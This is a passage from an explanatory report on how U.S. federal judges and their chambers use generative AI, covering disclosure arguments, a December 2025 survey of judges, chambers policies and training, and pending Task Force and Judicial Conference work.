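Published arguments for leaving disclosure to discretion are mostly about lawyers. Judge John Nalbandian of the Sixth Circuit worries that disclosure rules will deter lawyers from using AI at all, because a judge may doubt a filing if its author admits using AI (Zoppo, *6th Circuit Judge Worries Court AI Disclosure Rules Could Deter Use*). Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown similarly argued in 2023 that orders requiring disclosure and certification may curtail the use of generative AI, even if unintentionally (summarized in eDiscovery Today, 2023). Nalbandian's worry applies at least as well to judges, because a losing party could seize on a note that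 AI had helped with an order, even if chambers had checked every line.

Another objection is that a special AI certificate adds little because Rule 11 already holds lawyers responsible for false filings. This argument is much weaker for judges, because no equivalent rule applies to them when they sign an order.

Grassley's demand for equal standards is also hard to apply because lawyers have no single standard. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the Northern District of California treats a lawyer's signature as confirmation that the lawyer has checked any AI-generated content, according to Yeary (2026). Since June 2026, New York's state courts have required lawyers to verify AI-assisted filings but not to disclose the use of AI, as LexBlog (2026) reported. A judge could therefore meet the standard that some courts set for lawyers without disclosing AI use, provided someone had checked the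 output.

A court could also use a certificate like Cronan's internally. Before docketing an order, a clerk would need a signed note stating whether anyone had used AI and who had checked the citations, quotations, outcomes and facts. An intern could still lie on the note, and the parties would learn nothing from it. But both judges said that the faulty drafts had skipped review, and a missing signature would have given the clerk a reason not to docket them.

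## Practice in chambers since the guidance, and what may replace it

Little is publicly known about how federal chambers use AI day to day. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues gathered the best evidence in December 2025, four months after the AO circulated the interim guidance, and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Four of the five authors work or study at Northwestern University. The fifth, Judge Rodriguez, saw the answers only after his co-authors had removed anything that identified a judge.

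The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and randomly selected about 29% of each group, 502 judges in all. This method, called stratified random sampling, keeps the types of judge in proportion. The researchers emailed the questionnaire on 2 December and had 112 replies when they closed it on 19 December, a response rate of 22.3%. Four of the 112 judges answered no questions and wrote back only that they did not use AI in their work.

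Of the 112 judges, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly. The most popular were Westlaw's AI research features (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%). But when asked what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had reported using a listed tool a few questions earlier. Most of the fifteen used the tools monthly or less, and some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Most of the judges surveyed therefore count as AI users by the first question but not by the second. Law360 went further and reported that more than half of all federal judges were at least experimenting with AI.

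Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only two judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Two selected "make decisions", which is close to what the guidance cautions against, but it is unclear whether they meant the outcome of a case or something minor. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 39.8% saying that others in chambers used AI for legal research. Those answers are less reliable because several judges wrote that they did not know what their staff did, and the intern behind the CorMedix opinion had told nobody about using ChatGPT.

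Interviews from the same autumn suggest similar caution among judges who adopted AI early. A partnership between the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute found that these judges used generative AI mainly for speeches, training materials and meeting notes, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case themselves. Because the partnership sought out early adopters, the interviews are weak evidence about other judges.

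### Chambers policies, training and access to tools

The researchers also asked judges for their policy on AI use by their chambers staff. The answers varied widely, and judges' written comments show that the answer categories overlap. Each example below comes from one judge.

| Policy | Share of 108 judges | What one judge in the group allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | Research and summaries, only inside Westlaw or Lexis |
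| Permitted | 25.9% | Research, but no reasoning or writing by AI |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Summaries and transcripts of hearings |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Research on Westlaw, nothing else |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Research on Westlaw or Lexis, no drafting |

Judges who "permit" AI and those who "formally prohibit" it seem to agree more than these labels suggest. Many accept AI as a starting point for research but refuse to let it write, so a clerk could do much the same work with it under either policy. The AO should worry more about the quarter of judges with no official policy, because their staff may have to guess what is allowed.

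The interim guidance includes recommendations on AI education, but four months later about 45% of judges surveyed said their court administration had not provided any AI training, and almost 16% were unsure. Only 29% had attended training, although nearly three-quarters of those who recalled an offer had taken it up. Among the three larger groups of judges, district judges, who run most federal trials, were the least likely to have attended, at 16.7%, compared with 40% of magistrate judges.

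The researchers did not ask whether judges had access to court-approved tools, so the only information on this comes from the judges' comments. One judge called the approved tools "basically nil". Another said the district would not receive any until the results of a pilot program were in. A third had official access but said nobody else in chambers did. The comments show that access was uneven, but not how many judges lacked it.

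### Why the survey cannot measure the guidance's effect

The survey's reported margin of error is plus or minus 9 percentage points for the whole sample. This covers only random sampling error, not any difference between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not. The share of AI users among all 502 judges could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or users may have kept quiet for fear of exposure. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to support any conclusion about their courts.

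None of the survey's questions, all printed in its appendix, mentions the interim guidance, the Task Force or the AO. The researchers did not ask whether judges had read the guidance, agreed with it or changed anything because of it. None of the published comments mentions the guidance either. One judge wrote that a task force was looking into AI policies. Another had banned generative AI in chambers and was waiting for "clear directions from the AO", although the AO had written to every court in July. That judge may have missed the memorandum or, like Neals, may have read it and not considered it clear direction.

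A question about the guidance would have helped, but it would not have isolated the guidance's effect. Nobody had asked federal judges the same questions before 31 July 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Every court received the guidance at once, so there is also no group of judges without it. The two withdrawn orders then became national news in October, and one respondent cited "recent instances" of judges publishing AI errors as the reason for not exploring the technology further. A judge who told the researchers that staff must verify all AI output may have taken that rule from the guidance, the news or ordinary professional habit.

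### "There are no standards right now"

In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (2026), Rodriguez said of the federal courts, "There are no standards right now," and added that federal judges were all working on an ad hoc basis. The AO had by then sent its guidance to every federal court.

Both can be true, because a standard sets a requirement that someone can apply and check, whereas Conrad described suggestions and temporary guideposts. A clerk cannot determine from advice to use "extreme caution" whether a particular product is safe for a particular exhibit. The advice on locally approved tools applies only in courts that have approved some. Rodriguez said the 94 districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge who now co-leads a law firm's AI group, told Law360 that many courts cannot approve tools because they lack money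 or dedicated IT staff.

Rodriguez also said that "nothing has been developed" and that "no one's providing us any guidance". Those statements are wrong if taken literally, but he was explaining why judges had turned to each other for help, so he probably meant practical help with choosing and using tools. By June he had made a narrower complaint to Law360, that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them. The survey's figures support only the complaint about training, and he helped write the survey.

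Rodriguez's own remedy is the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which he founded in January 2026 with Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of Colorado and Judge Schlegel of Louisiana. Only judges may join, vendors are excluded, and members can ask one another questions in an open forum roughly every quarter. It had about 350 members by June. Braswell told Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) that judges tend "to start from a place of fear" and that the group wants them to start from knowledge instead. Rodriguez is also working on a generative AI tool for his district that other federal courts could later adopt. These efforts fill some of the gap, but they reach judges who volunteer, and those judges are probably not the most likely to make mistakes with AI.

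### Binding rules or local choice

Neals and Grassley both want something firmer than suggestions. Neals asked for formal, universal policies after his chambers withdrew the CorMedix opinion. In his October 2025 Senate speech, Grassley called on the AO and the Judicial Conference to produce "decisive and meaningful guidance" quickly, and every judge to formalize safeguards in chambers. He warned that "we'll step in" if the judiciary did not fix the problem (Senate Judiciary Committee).

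He did not say what Congress would do. Congress controls the courts' funding and can legislate on their procedure, but a law on how judges must research or write opinions would invite a dispute over judicial independence. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, avoids the issue. It would create a task force to study speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, but not clerks' use of ChatGPT to draft orders. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*, the 15 members would examine accuracy, privacy and civil liberties.

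Magistrate Judge Goddard, who trains other judges to use AI tools, takes a different view. "The best approach is to run towards technology, not away from it," she told Bloomberg Government, which reported that Neals's ban had dismayed supporters of AI. Schlegel made a similar point to Axios, noting that courts kept holding video hearings after one lawyer appeared on screen as a cat. The comparison slightly understates the risk of AI, because an invented quotation can go unnoticed in a ruling for weeks, whereas everyone at that hearing could see the problem immediately.

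Some survey responses support Goddard's approach. One judge said that staff caught using AI would probably lose their jobs, but was open to allowing it if the team received training. But another judge let law clerks try CoCounsel, a legal AI product, then banned AI for case research and decisions after the team agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Training would not necessarily change that judge's mind, since the ban was based on experience.

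Goddard and Neals agree that a chambers needs rules on AI, since Goddard has written guidelines for her own staff, but they disagree about what the rules should say. Who should write the rules is a separate question, because a national policy could encourage AI and a system of local choice lets any judge ban it.

There are good arguments for local choice. Federal courts do different work, and a tool that suits a bankruptcy court's routine orders may be wrong for a criminal trial. In the survey, 6.7% of bankruptcy judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, compared with about 26% of district judges, although both groups were small. AI products also change faster than a body that meets twice a year can write policy for them. If one district picks a poor tool, the damage is mostly limited to that district, whereas a national mandate would spread the mistake to every court. Rodriguez's argument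 that judges should decide how far to trust AI output also supports local choice.

These arguments are strongest for judges who have made a choice, and a quarter of those surveyed had no official policy. Litigants cannot choose their judge, so an AI-assisted order should be checked with the same care whichever judge is assigned the case. Security is also hard to treat as a local matter, because a breach of a shared system would affect more than the district that caused it. One respondent feared that AI could infect the courts' email and operating systems. The evidence so far supports national minimum rules on security and verification more strongly than a national list of permitted tasks.

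State courts have tried arrangements between the two. California's Judicial Council required the state's trial courts to adopt policies on generative AI in 2025, Law360 reported, and several, including San Francisco's, chose to make training mandatory. New Jersey's state courts built an internal AI tool that keeps documents within the judiciary's own systems. The tool grew from 11 pilot users in early 2025 to more than 2,000, all of whom are invited to training (Law360). A federal version of the California rule would cost little and would address the chambers that have no policy. The New Jersey model would do more for judges who have no approved tool, but it would need funding.

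### What the Task Force and the Judicial Conference are preparing

The AI Task Force has not yet said publicly which approach it favors. According to a second-hand account by InternetUA, its chairman, Judge Thomas, said in September 2026, after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, that the 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the interim guidance of July 2025. The issues extend beyond chambers to probation, pretrial services, public defenders, ethics training and managing costs.

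Thomas expected further recommendations within the following year. The matter should then go on the Judicial Conference's agenda. The account does not describe the other 29 recommendations or say whether anyone has adopted them. If the Task Force takes the full year, the interim guidance will have been in place for more than two years before the Conference considers a replacement. The Conference could still send the proposals back or leave the choice to individual courts.

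Thomas described the goal as effective and safe use. His examples from the appeals courts were reading handwritten filings and checking appeal documents, which are both administrative tasks. Two judges in the December survey had written that they would welcome a tool for handwritten filings. Administrative uses are easier to defend than drafting, and the Task Force may agree on them first.

Its work is separate from the judiciary's slow effort to write rules on AI-generated evidence, so a delay in those rules does not hold up advice for chambers. The rules concern what parties may put before a court, not how judges use AI. In May 2026 the advisers on the rules put off action while they studied a different survey, of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*).

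A decision about legal research software may affect chambers sooner than any new policy. Conrad asked the Judicial Conference's committees to consider whether to switch on generative AI functions in the research products that the courts buy. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) reported in March that its committee on court administration was consulting five other committees and would decide once it had their views. The budget committee was discussing the long-term cost of enabling AI tools throughout the judiciary. The question was still open three months after 38.4% of the surveyed judges had reported using Westlaw's AI features. Pilot programs and individual trials may account for some of that use. One respondent wanted AI on Lexis or Westlaw but wrote that it was "not yet allowed". Enabling it would give many more chambers a common tool, and the judiciary would then have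 a practical reason to say which of its functions staff may use.

In his October 2025 letter for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, Conrad said the Task Force also "may recommend" a website where judges and staff could post local AI uses, rules and policies and discuss how to use AI safely. The site is not known to have launched.
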